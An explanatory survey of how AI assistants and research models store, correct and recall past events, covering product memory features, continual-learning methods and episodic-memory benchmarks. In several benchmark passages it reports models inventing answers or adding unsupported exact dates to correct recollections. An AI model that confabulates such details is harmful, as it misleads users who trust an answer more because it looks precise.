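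Anthropic's older memory system for Claude wrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a newer system that saves separate topics during the conversation. If a user mentions a new job in the morning, a chat started that afternoon can already use it. Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects an employer's old name in one file, so that every later conversation uses the correct one.

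On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and it links to the ones it uses. A topic file may contain only the fact that Tom works at a hospital, but the chat of 8 June is a record of the event itself. Claude does not save health or other sensitive topics in topic files by default, so if Tom changed jobs because of an illness, the file should contain the change but not the reason.

Gemini once relied on statements that users asked it to keep, such as "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A teacher who became a nurse had to remember to change that statement. Google's *Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user connects them. Gemini could then find the new job in an email, even if the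 user never mentioned it in a chat.

Venkatachary calls the method behind this "context packing". The model searches the user's data, and the system puts the relevant pieces in the context window. He acknowledges that Gemini may miss a major change such as a divorce, and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may treat a future deadline as past, or overlook a correction and recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. It also tends to take a confirmation email as proof that something happened. It could therefore conclude from an offer letter that Tom took a job he had turned down.

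In November 2026 Google added a Memory summary to Gemini, a page of personal details sorted under headings such as work and relationships (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Users can edit or delete these details and see the history of changes. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the summary listed this in English. After Ellis asked Gemini to remove the fact, it could no longer say how many cats there were, but it remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats.

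### Correcting and deleting

Information stored in several places is hard to correct. Ellis's cats are a harmless example. By September, Tom's old job may be recorded in dozens of chats, a summary, a note file and the embeddings of many passages, and correcting one of these does not correct the others.

According to the companies' own instructions, users do much of the work of deleting memories themselves. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from every source that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option in the memory summary makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete anything. Claude's older daily summary automatically dropped material from deleted conversations within 24 hours. The newer system updates memory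 immediately, but it keeps topic entries until the user deletes them, even if the user has already deleted the chat they came from.

Research on agent memory also focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of memory they address, and a single work could count for several stages. They found 269 on retrieving information and 200 on writing it, but 127 on updating, 66 on forgetting and only 27 on rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad memory caused. They call these counts scoping estimates, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on deletion and rollback, so a neutral sample would probably be even more lopsided. The share of each year's works that dealt with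 forgetting, auditing or rollback did rise from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

A fact can remain in an AI system's memory after the system appears to have forgotten it. Many systems "forget" little-used memories only by ranking them lower, so the right query can still retrieve them. Others delete the record that the user can see but keep the summary that the system wrote from it earlier. To delete a fact completely, a system would also have to remove it from everything derived from it, which is possible only if the system has recorded where each summary came from.

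Rollback is harder still. Suppose the assistant's memory still lists Tom's old job in August, so the assistant pays to renew his permit. Correcting the job record in September does not bring the money back, and unless the system recorded which memory led to the payment, it cannot find out what else it did because of that memory. None of the 435 works reported how well a system recovered after its memory had been corrupted.

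Ding and colleagues propose that each stored item should carry its source, its time, its permitted uses and links to the actions it influenced. When the assistant learned a new fact, it would mark the old one as out of date without erasing it, so it could still answer correctly if Tom asked where he worked in May. Keeping this history makes deletion harder, because a log that nobody can alter also preserves whatever the user wanted removed. Ding and colleagues found no work that had resolved this conflict.

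## Can a model store new events in its weights?

The assistants described so far remember Tom's move to the hospital because software saved text about it. A brain keeps a memory by changing the connections between its cells. The closest equivalent for a model would be to train it on the conversation of 8 June, so that it could answer the question about the parking permit without a search. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during new training.

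### Why new training damages old knowledge

Training consists of many small corrections to a network's weights. The software compares the network's answer with the right one and computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the move.

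A network with only three weights can show how this goes wrong. It has to answer two questions:

first answer = w + a

second answer = w + b

The first answer is w + a, the second is w + b, and all three weights start at 0. Suppose the right first answer is 2. Training raises w and a equally, to 1 each, because they contribute equally. Training then moves on to the second question, whose right answer is 5. The network gives 1, which is 4 too low, so w and b each rise by 2. The second answer is now 3 + 2 = 5, but the first has risen from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4.

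The network could have learned both answers, because w = 1, a = 1 and b = 4 would answer both questions correctly. Training did not find these values because it no longer counted errors on the first question. Mixing in the old question would have fixed the problem, as it did in McClelland and colleagues' penguin experiment. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that rehearses old material has more to rehearse as it gains experience.

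Ideally, a model should learn a one-time event in one step. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the second question moves its answer only from 1 to 1.08. With a rate of 0.5, one step gets the second answer exactly right but moves the first from 2 to 4. Whatever the learning rate, the first answer shifts half as far as the second. Above a rate of 1, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training never converges.

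Larger networks have the same difficulty. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, write that the effect of new data is usually "either too large or too small", for poorly understood reasons. Developers with a lot of new data to add therefore often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together.

Lin and colleagues trained all the weights of a language model on 1,000 trivia facts at different learning rates, then scored it from 0 to 1 on those facts and on a separate set of general knowledge questions. At each of the three lowest rates, the model scored 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on the other questions, so the training had apparently had no effect. At a rate of 0.2, it scored 0.65 on the new facts but only 0.01 on the other questions. At a rate of 2, it scored zero on both.

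### Why a model may know a fact in only one wording

Even when training works, the model may learn to reproduce a sentence without learning to use the fact it states. For example, training on "Marta joined the office on Monday" makes "Monday" more likely after "Marta joined the office on". But it may have little effect on the answer to "Who is the newest person here?", because that question has hardly any words in common with the training sentence.

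O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and either repeated each fact in two fixed formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and practical consequences.

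The models then had to answer new questions, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After repetition, the lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict ones, which means the models could often recite a fact they could not use. Varied examples cut the difference to 3 or 4 points.

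In the next experiment, the smaller model learned twenty facts, one after another. By the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned every fact by repetition, and 46% if it had learned them all from varied examples. A further test showed that whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned the later ones, while how it learned the fact itself had no clear effect. O'Neill and colleagues note that repetition changed the weights more, which may be part of the reason.

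The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt. That score comes from the lenient grading, so it is not exactly comparable with the 46%, but putting the fact in the prompt clearly worked much better than training.

Some of the lost facts had left traces. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet the original sentence typically kept 69% of the likelihood it had gained in training. Roughly 70% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This resembles a failure of retrieval more than a failure of storage, as if Tom looked at Marta and could only think of the name of the person he met after her. The evidence is indirect, though, because O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the right answers could be recovered.

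They tested semantic memory, since a melting point isn't tied to a date or place. An event would be harder to store, because the model would also have to store when and where it happened and distinguish it from similar events.

### LoRA: a small add-on beside the weights

One way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out the rule:

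new weights = W + (α / r) B A

Here α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank, which is the number of rows in A and columns in B. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed a measure of AGI in 2025, suggest that an adapter that keeps adjusting to experience could serve as a long-term memory. The results so far are discouraging when all the experience ends up in the same weights. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their twenty facts and merged each adapter into the model before training the next, so their figures of 1% and 46% are for LoRA. They also tried keeping the adapters separate but all active, with a penalty that made them respond to different directions in the input. The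 penalty reduced the overlap between adapters by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it.

Continually training one adapter on new material changes the model's general behaviour but leaves no separate record of any event. Giving each event its own adapter is closer to episodic memory. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) compares the original network to the cortex and each adapter to an engram, the group of cells that holds a particular memory. It cites recent work in which a gating circuit activates the adapter that best fits the current cue, allowing a model to store a long stream of episodes with little forgetting. In the three-weight network, this would mean keeping w unchanged and adding a new b for every event.

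With this design, software could delete the adapter for 8 June without changing the others. But the gate has to find the right adapter, and a question about parking has little in common with a chat about night shifts, whether the chat is stored in an adapter or a text file. Adapters are also large. One that covered 200 matrices of the size above would take about 52 megabytes at 2 bytes per number, while a dated note about Tom's move takes less than 100 bytes.

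Training an adapter for every conversation would also be slow. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, in which a second network generates an adapter directly from a text.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning: changing a few hundred slots

Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to find the weights needed to store a new fact and change only those. They replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four heads, and combines their values.

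Changing every slot that a new fact uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore gives each slot a score, adapted from a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (c / C) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here c is the number of times the new material reads the slot, and C is its total number of reads across all slots. N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary training text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. If all of them do, the logarithm is zero and so is the score, however often the new material reads the slot. A training step then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them when the model was learning single facts:

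new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The other slots and the rest of the network stay frozen. In the three-weight network, this would freeze w and let b rise to 4.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters the 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

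In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model of half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. The model improved by 2.5 percentage points on those questions and stayed within about one point of its original scores on both tests of forgetting. Models trained with LoRA or full finetuning improved more but also forgot more.

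The method still needs many wordings of each fact. Lin and colleagues found that the model reads different slots for different phrasings of a fact, and that typically 100 to 500 slots were common to all the phrasings and the test question. To target these shared slots, they filled each training batch with up to 64 paraphrases of a single fact. A system that heard about Tom's new job only once would therefore have to write dozens of paraphrases itself.

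The memory also doesn't contain identifiable events. Each fact is spread over many slots, a slot may help store several facts, and nothing records when the model learned any of them. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for facts for now. They hope sparse updates will eventually help models learn from mistakes and feedback, for example when writing code.

### Titans and nested learning: weights that change during use

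The methods so far involve separate rounds of training. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built a model with a small extra network, M, whose weights change while the model reads. As in attention, the model turns each token into a key k and a value v. The extra network learns to produce the value when given the key, and its error is:

error = |M(k) − v|²

At each token, two equations update the network's weights:

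Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ × gradient of the error

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient measures surprise. If the network already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and the weights barely change. If Tom mentions a hospital after months of talking about an office, the gradient is large and so is the update, which θ scales. The term with η is momentum. It carries some of the surprise to the next few tokens, so the network also stores what follows a surprising word, which could include the date Tom starts.

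The factor with α is decay, which removes old entries gradually. If α were always 0.01, about 37% of an entry would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The model therefore sets α, η and θ separately for each token, using what it learned in ordinary training about when to keep and when to forget. In a test on long texts, the accuracy of the memory network alone fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum and to 85.6% without decay.

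The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters. When one piece of information was hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text, the best version found it 95% to 98% of the time. Mamba2, an earlier design that also compresses past input, found it at most 5% of the time. A fine-tuned Titans model did better than GPT-4 on questions that required combining facts scattered through very long documents.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description because the code was not public. In their small versions, the memory consistently helped, but the whole model did not always beat standard ones. They also froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, the model's scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the frozen parts may keep producing keys and values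 that no longer suit the changing memory.

Titans also has a more basic limitation as a long-term memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of updating as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears once the context is gone. A Titans model could therefore retain the news about Tom throughout a very long session and still start the next one without it.

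Their own proposal generalises the idea of fast and slow learning from complementary learning systems theory. Nested learning fills the gap between attention and the fixed weights with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C changes its weights θ only once every C tokens:

new θ = old θ − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × gradient)

A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. A slower block may still hold that knowledge, and in some versions it can pass it back by setting the state from which the fast block restarts. A model called Hope combines these blocks with a self-modifying version of Titans.

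The researchers added such blocks to existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. In one test, a model learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, then translated from both. An ordinary model that relied on its context did far worse than when it learned each language separately. The version with three added levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had when learning the languages separately.

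The designs did much worse at picking out one item among several, which episodic memory often requires. When the researchers hid several labelled items in 16,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer, which uses attention, found the right one 61.4% of the time. Titans without attention found it 8.2% of the time and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope with ordinary attention scored 60.8%, which suggests that the ability came from attention. Titans and Hope compress everything they read into the same weights without keeping events separate, so memories of two mornings at the same coffee machine would probably get mixed up.

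### Continual backpropagation: keeping the ability to learn

Networks that train for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. They trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a single-layer network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

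Many of the networks' units, the artificial counterparts of nerve cells, had become inactive or nearly identical to one another. Continual backpropagation is ordinary training with an extra step that recycles such units. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

Every so often, it resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. A new unit can't be replaced until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

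With this change, the image networks kept their ability to learn over 5,000 tasks. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With a standard method, the robot improved for about 3 million time steps, but then its performance collapsed until it failed at every attempt. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it was still improving after 50 million steps.

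Continual backpropagation does not store events, and the researchers distinguish the problem it solves from catastrophic forgetting. It might even harm episodic memory, because a unit that helps store something that happened once and hasn't been asked about since would probably have a low score and be among the first replaced.

### EM-LLM: separate events without new weights

Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, also use surprise, but to divide up the model's input. Their system, EM-LLM, works with an existing model and changes none of its weights. As the model reads, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the system marks a possible boundary between two events wherever the actual token was unlikely enough:

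−log P(token) > μ + γσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over recent tokens, and γ sets how sensitive the system is. If μ is 2, σ is 1.5 and γ is 1, the threshold is 3.5, and a token exceeds it if the model gave that token a probability below about 3%. The system then shifts the boundaries so that tokens have similar keys within an event and dissimilar keys across events.

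It stores the keys and values of each event outside the context window. Each layer then retrieves the events that best match its current query, along with some events close to them in time. Including these nearby events helps when related facts are in separate passages, so finding either of Tom's two messages about the hospital job could bring back both.

EM-LLM found a hidden passkey in texts of up to 10 million tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 30.5% higher than a strong text-retrieval system on a set of long-document tasks. It averaged 51.3 on those tasks, compared with 51.1 for InfLLM, a similar system that cuts the input into blocks of fixed length. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from retrieving keys and values rather than from cutting at points of surprise. Still, in transcripts of three podcasts, EM-LLM's cuts fell closer to the boundaries that listeners had marked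 than fixed or random cuts did.

EM-LLM therefore stores identifiable events in their original order, but it stores an event's date only if the text mentions it. The store is also large. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token for the keys and values across its 32 layers, so 10 million tokens would take about 1.3 terabytes.

### From small models to products

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small models. The table gives the largest language model in the experiments described above.

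| Method | What changes | Largest language model | Keeps events separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Thin matrices added to frozen weights | 8 billion parameters | Only with one adapter per event |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few hundred or thousand memory slots | 1.3 billion | No |
| Titans | A small memory network, during use | 760 million | No |
| Nested learning | Blocks with different update intervals | 8 billion | No |
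| Continual backpropagation | All weights, plus resets of little-used units | None | No |
| EM-LLM | No weights | 8 billion | Yes |

Dohare and colleagues left out language models because a systematic study would have needed many training runs, each costing millions of dollars. For the other methods, results from a model of a few billion parameters may not carry over to a much larger one. A larger model might have more room for new facts, but it also has more existing knowledge to damage.

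In December 2025, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues still described language models as "largely static" after deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's descriptions of memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are consistent with this.

Text also has practical advantages for a company with millions of users. If Tom's conversations changed the weights that everyone shares, news of his job could appear in a stranger's answers. A personal adapter would prevent this, but the company would have to store one for each user and load it for every conversation. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so the company would also have to retrain every adapter whenever it replaced the underlying model, whereas a new model can read Tom's old notes immediately.

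## How well do systems recall past events from text and conversation?

Developers often test a long context window by hiding one sentence in a lot of unrelated text. For example, they might put "Tom's locker code is 4417" in the middle of a hundred essays and then ask the model for the code. EM-LLM passed a test like this with texts of up to 10 million tokens. Passing shows that a model can retrieve a sentence from anywhere in its input, which any system with a good memory must be able to do.

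But finding this sentence is a weak test of episodic memory. The sentence is easy to find because no other sentence in the essays mentions Tom or a locker, and the model does not need to know when it appeared, what came before it or who wrote it. Tom's own memories are much more alike. He has stood at the same coffee machine on hundreds of mornings, and to remember meeting Marta there, he has to separate that morning from the others. Researchers have therefore built tests in which many events are similar or the answer depends on their order.

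### Books full of overlapping events

*Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) tests how well models recall events from whole books generated for the test. Each event has a date, a place, a main character and something that happens. The researchers drew these from fixed lists and picked some items much more often than others, so one character may appear in many chapters and another in only one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a chapter for each event. No two chapters share both a date and a character, or both a date and a place. Because the events are fictional, a model cannot know them from its training.

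The main book has 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens, and comes with 686 questions. A typical one is "What is the most recent location where Ezra Edwards was observed?" Others ask for everyone involved in events on a given date, or everything that happened to a given character in a given place. Some questions are about events that never happened, and the right answer is that there were none.

Many questions have several right answers. The score therefore combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave:

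F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Edwards visited six places and the model lists four, three of which are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. The table shows average scores for four of the 11 systems in the study, all built on models from 2024.

| System | No matching event | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in context | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
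| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini, whole book in context | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on the book's events | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o did well when at most one event matched the question and much worse when several did. OpenAI's o1-mini was the best at recognising that an event had never happened, but apparently only because it rarely reported any event. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini was trained on questions with exactly one matching event, and it invented an answer whenever there was none.

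Systems had even more trouble with the order of events. When a character had two or more events, the best systems identified the latest one 36% of the time, and no system gave the complete list in more than 18% of cases. Systems found events most easily from a description of what happened and least easily from a date alone. The books are easier than ordinary life in one respect, because every chapter states its date, while a person more often has to place an event relative to another, such as "the week after the party".

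### Which passage came first?

The Sequence Order Recall Task directly tests memory for the order of passages in a text. In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) took pairs of passages, each 20 or 50 words long, from nine books and asked LLMs which had come first. In one example, from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the correct answer is "I saw the reflection of that thought in Poirot's next question," which comes before "Mademoiselle, it is of no importance what I think."

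Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The 155 human readers, who had finished the novel about a week earlier on average, got 64% of the pairs of 50-word passages right, and 76% when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart. Models that had not seen the books stayed below 60%. With a short excerpt in context, the best models reached 95%, but they did worse as the excerpt grew. Mixtral 8x22B averaged 95% on excerpts of up to 2,500 words and 79% on excerpts of 10,000 to 20,000 words. The smaller Mixtral 8x7B fell from 89% to 56%, although all of this text fitted in its context window. Fine-tuning two models on the books did not noticeably help either one.

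With retrieval, accuracy at recalling the order of passages in a book was only 55% to 67%. The search returned passages in order of their similarity to the question, so the model could not tell which had come first in the book. When the researchers selected cases where the search had returned the right passages in their original order, Llama 3 8B got about 90% right. A memory system could avoid many of these errors by storing each passage's position or date, which takes very little space.

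In a follow-up, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) put the complete novel *Roger Ackroyd* into the context of two Llama 3.1 models. Like human readers, the models were much better at ordering passages that were far apart than passages that were close together, and they got at least 70% of the most distant pairs right. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people at any distance. This is not very impressive, because the model had the whole text in its context, while the people had finished the book up to a month before.

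When the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, the models did about as well, so they were not inferring the order from the plot. The researchers traced the ability to a single attention head, which recovers a signal of how far into the text a passage first appeared.

Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models of the time used facts near the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle.

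### Conversations with an assistant

Most people will rely on an AI system's memory in conversation. Two of the most widely used tests of this are LongMemEval and LoCoMo. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Some questions need a single fact from one chat. Others combine information from several chats, depend on the order of events, or concern a fact that has changed, such as where someone works. Thirty of the questions have no answer in the history. LoCoMo has 1,540 usable questions about ten very long dialogues.

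*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reported some of the newest scores in October. Yadav tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a local machine, with a memory system that his company develops. The model answered 92.6% of the LongMemEval questions correctly from 24,000 tokens of selected passages, and 92.8% with the whole history in its context. These nearly equal scores suggest that LongMemEval does not measure the system's memory very well. The standard histories are only about 115,000 tokens long, according to Penfield's *Proposal*, and every leading model can now hold that much in its context.

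The same histories are still difficult for a weaker model. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 2025. It answered 22.2% of the questions correctly with up to 100,000 tokens of history in context, and 78.0% when a plain text search picked out passages for it. The 100,000-token limit cut off the oldest part of some histories, and the two studies used different graders, but most of the gap between 22% and Yadav's 93% is probably due to the difference between the models.

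Zhou and colleagues also tested six memory systems that turn conversations into summaries, extracted facts or linked notes. The best scored 64.0%, well below plain search over the original chats. Some systems discarded the necessary information when they wrote their notes, while others kept it but failed to find it. Building the notes could take hours per conversation. Changing only the search model shifted plain search's score by 14.8 percentage points, so a developer can make a memory system look good by comparing it with a weak search.

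LoCoMo also has problems, since its scores can depend on what the grader reads. When the grader, GPT-5.5, compared each answer with the reference answer, Yadav's system scored 78.2%. When GPT-5.5 could also read the full conversation, the same answers scored 90.9%. Yadav prefers the second method because a reference answer may be incomplete, but he has not shown that it agrees better with human graders.

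*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%, so a perfect system graded strictly against them would score about 94%. The automated grader also accepted up to 63% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong.

Companies that sell memory systems use these benchmarks to criticize each other's products. Zep, a competitor of Mem0, points out that Mem0 scored about 68% on LoCoMo in its own results, while a model that read the whole conversation scored 73%. Zep also complains that LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, such as a user's job. Zep has an interest in making Mem0 look bad, but anyone can check both points.

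### Up to ten million tokens

Longer histories are harder to handle without a memory system. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a test with 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens and 20 questions about each. Earlier tests often joined unrelated chats, which makes the right chat easy to pick out. For BEAM, language models wrote each conversation from a plan with a timeline and an imaginary user who has a job, a family and friends. Human reviewers then selected the valid questions.

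The questions cover ten abilities, including putting events in order and noticing contradictions. Suppose Tom said in March that he had never had a parking permit and complained in May about what his permit cost. If he later asks whether he has ever had one, the system should point out the contradiction. The grader gives each answer a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point on a list of what it should contain.

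Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.24 with conversations of 100,000 tokens in its context, 0.20 with a million and 0.12 with 10 million, though only the most recent part of the 10-million-token conversations fit. Retrieval helped most with these longest conversations, raising Llama 4 Maverick's average from 0.10 to 0.25. No system in the study averaged more than 0.06 on contradictions at any length, and scores for ordering events were mostly around 0.2. Contradictions are hard for retrieval because a search may find only one of two conflicting statements, which then looks reliable.

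Newer systems have done much better. In October 2026, Yadav's memory system averaged 0.74 on 300 of the questions about million-token conversations, and plain retrieval averaged 0.71. In the 2025 study, no method averaged more than 0.34 at that length. These figures are only roughly comparable, partly because graders may differ. Zhou and colleagues noticed that BEAM's published grading instructions left out the question, and corrected this for their own tests. Still, plain retrieval improved about as much as the memory system, so most of the progress probably came from better models.

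### Questions about an agent's own past

In all of these tests, someone else wrote the history, whereas *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's memory of its own actions. Agents played 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with pictures. A program recorded each game and turned the record into about 80 questions, which the same agent then answered. One example is "At which step did you first collect diamond?", which can be a trick question because the agent may never have found a diamond. Another question is about what the agent did four steps before it first went to sleep.

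With the record of its game in context, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 49.7% of the questions about the text adventures and 43.8% of those about Crafter. The best result on the text adventures was 51.9%, from Qwen3-32B with A-MEM, a system of linked notes. Agents were worst at finding patterns over many steps, such as the longest run of moves in one direction, and at saying where things had been in Crafter. No system got more than about a quarter of the questions about those locations right.

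Eleven people also played the text adventures. They answered 23.2% of the questions correctly from memory, 65.6% when they could search the record for up to a minute per question, and 71.6% with three minutes. GPT-5.1 did much better than people did from memory, but it also had the record, so 65.6% is the fairer comparison. Many of the questions test searching and counting as much as remembering.

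Agents scored lower after longer games. Those with Mem0 averaged 44.4% after games of fewer than 200 steps and 29.2% after games that reached the 200-step limit. The decrease was smaller with A-MEM, from 52.6% to 47.5%.

The researchers also had every agent answer questions about the same games, which GPT-4.1 had played. GPT-5.1 without a memory system did relatively better on these games, while the agents with the note-taking systems A-MEM and LangMem did relatively better on games they had played themselves. A benchmark with a fixed history could therefore underrate systems that choose what to save as they go.

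### Which tests are nearly saturated

A test is saturated when scores are so high that the remaining differences mostly reflect faulty questions, inconsistent grading or chance. The table compares the latest scores above with Yadav's result on a longer version of LongMemEval.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, 115,000 tokens | Qwen 3.8 27B, whole history | 93% |
| LoCoMo | Qwen 3.8 27B with MemStrata | 78% or 91%, depending on the grading |
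| LongMemEval, 1.5 million tokens | Qwen 3.8 27B with MemStrata | 85% |
| BEAM, a million tokens | MemStrata | 0.74 |
| EMemBench, text adventures | Qwen3-32B with A-MEM | 52% |

The standard LongMemEval is close to saturated. When Yadav repeated identical requests, 1.5% to 2.3% of the grades changed, so a difference of a point or two between systems means very little. LoCoMo is probably close to saturated too, given the errors in its reference answers. Yadav also used both tests while developing his system, which may have raised its scores.

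BEAM and the longer version of LongMemEval are not saturated. On the longer version, most of the additional mistakes were on questions that required information from several chats or knowledge of the order of events. Qwen 3.8 27B is far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. The results for EMemBench and the books of overlapping events come from older models, so they are a better guide to how hard the tests are than to what the newest systems can do.

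### Why the same errors recur

Questions that match several events are harder to answer because omitting one event makes the answer wrong. A system that finds each event 90% of the time, independently of the others, finds all six of a character's events only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. If the system relies on a search that returns ten passages, it also cannot retrieve events described only in the eleventh. Li and colleagues found that agents regularly undercounted events for similar reasons.

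Systems mix up similar events because they retrieve events by similarity. Two mornings at the coffee machine have nearly the same embedding, and the detail that distinguishes them may be a single word. Agents in EMemBench sometimes counted every attempt to chop down a tree when asked how often they had collected wood. Systems also tend to lose the order of events when they extract facts without their dates or sort passages by relevance.

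Many invented details are small additions to an otherwise correct memory. Yadav reviewed 30 answers that the stricter grading had rejected, all based on passages that Zep's system had selected. The main point was right in 27, but 25 added something that the conversation did not support. Most often this was an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week" or "last year". A user would find such an error hard to notice, because an exact date makes an answer look more reliable.

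A system can avoid inventing events by refusing to answer, but then it also misses real ones. With Mem0, GPT-5.1 correctly handled 92.1% of EMemBench's trick questions but only 43.4% of the simplest real ones. With the full record in context, it correctly handled 46.9% of the trick questions and 76.7% of the simplest real ones. Mem0 would seem to have greatly improved the agent's memory if the trick questions were the only test.

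### When an old memory is worse than none

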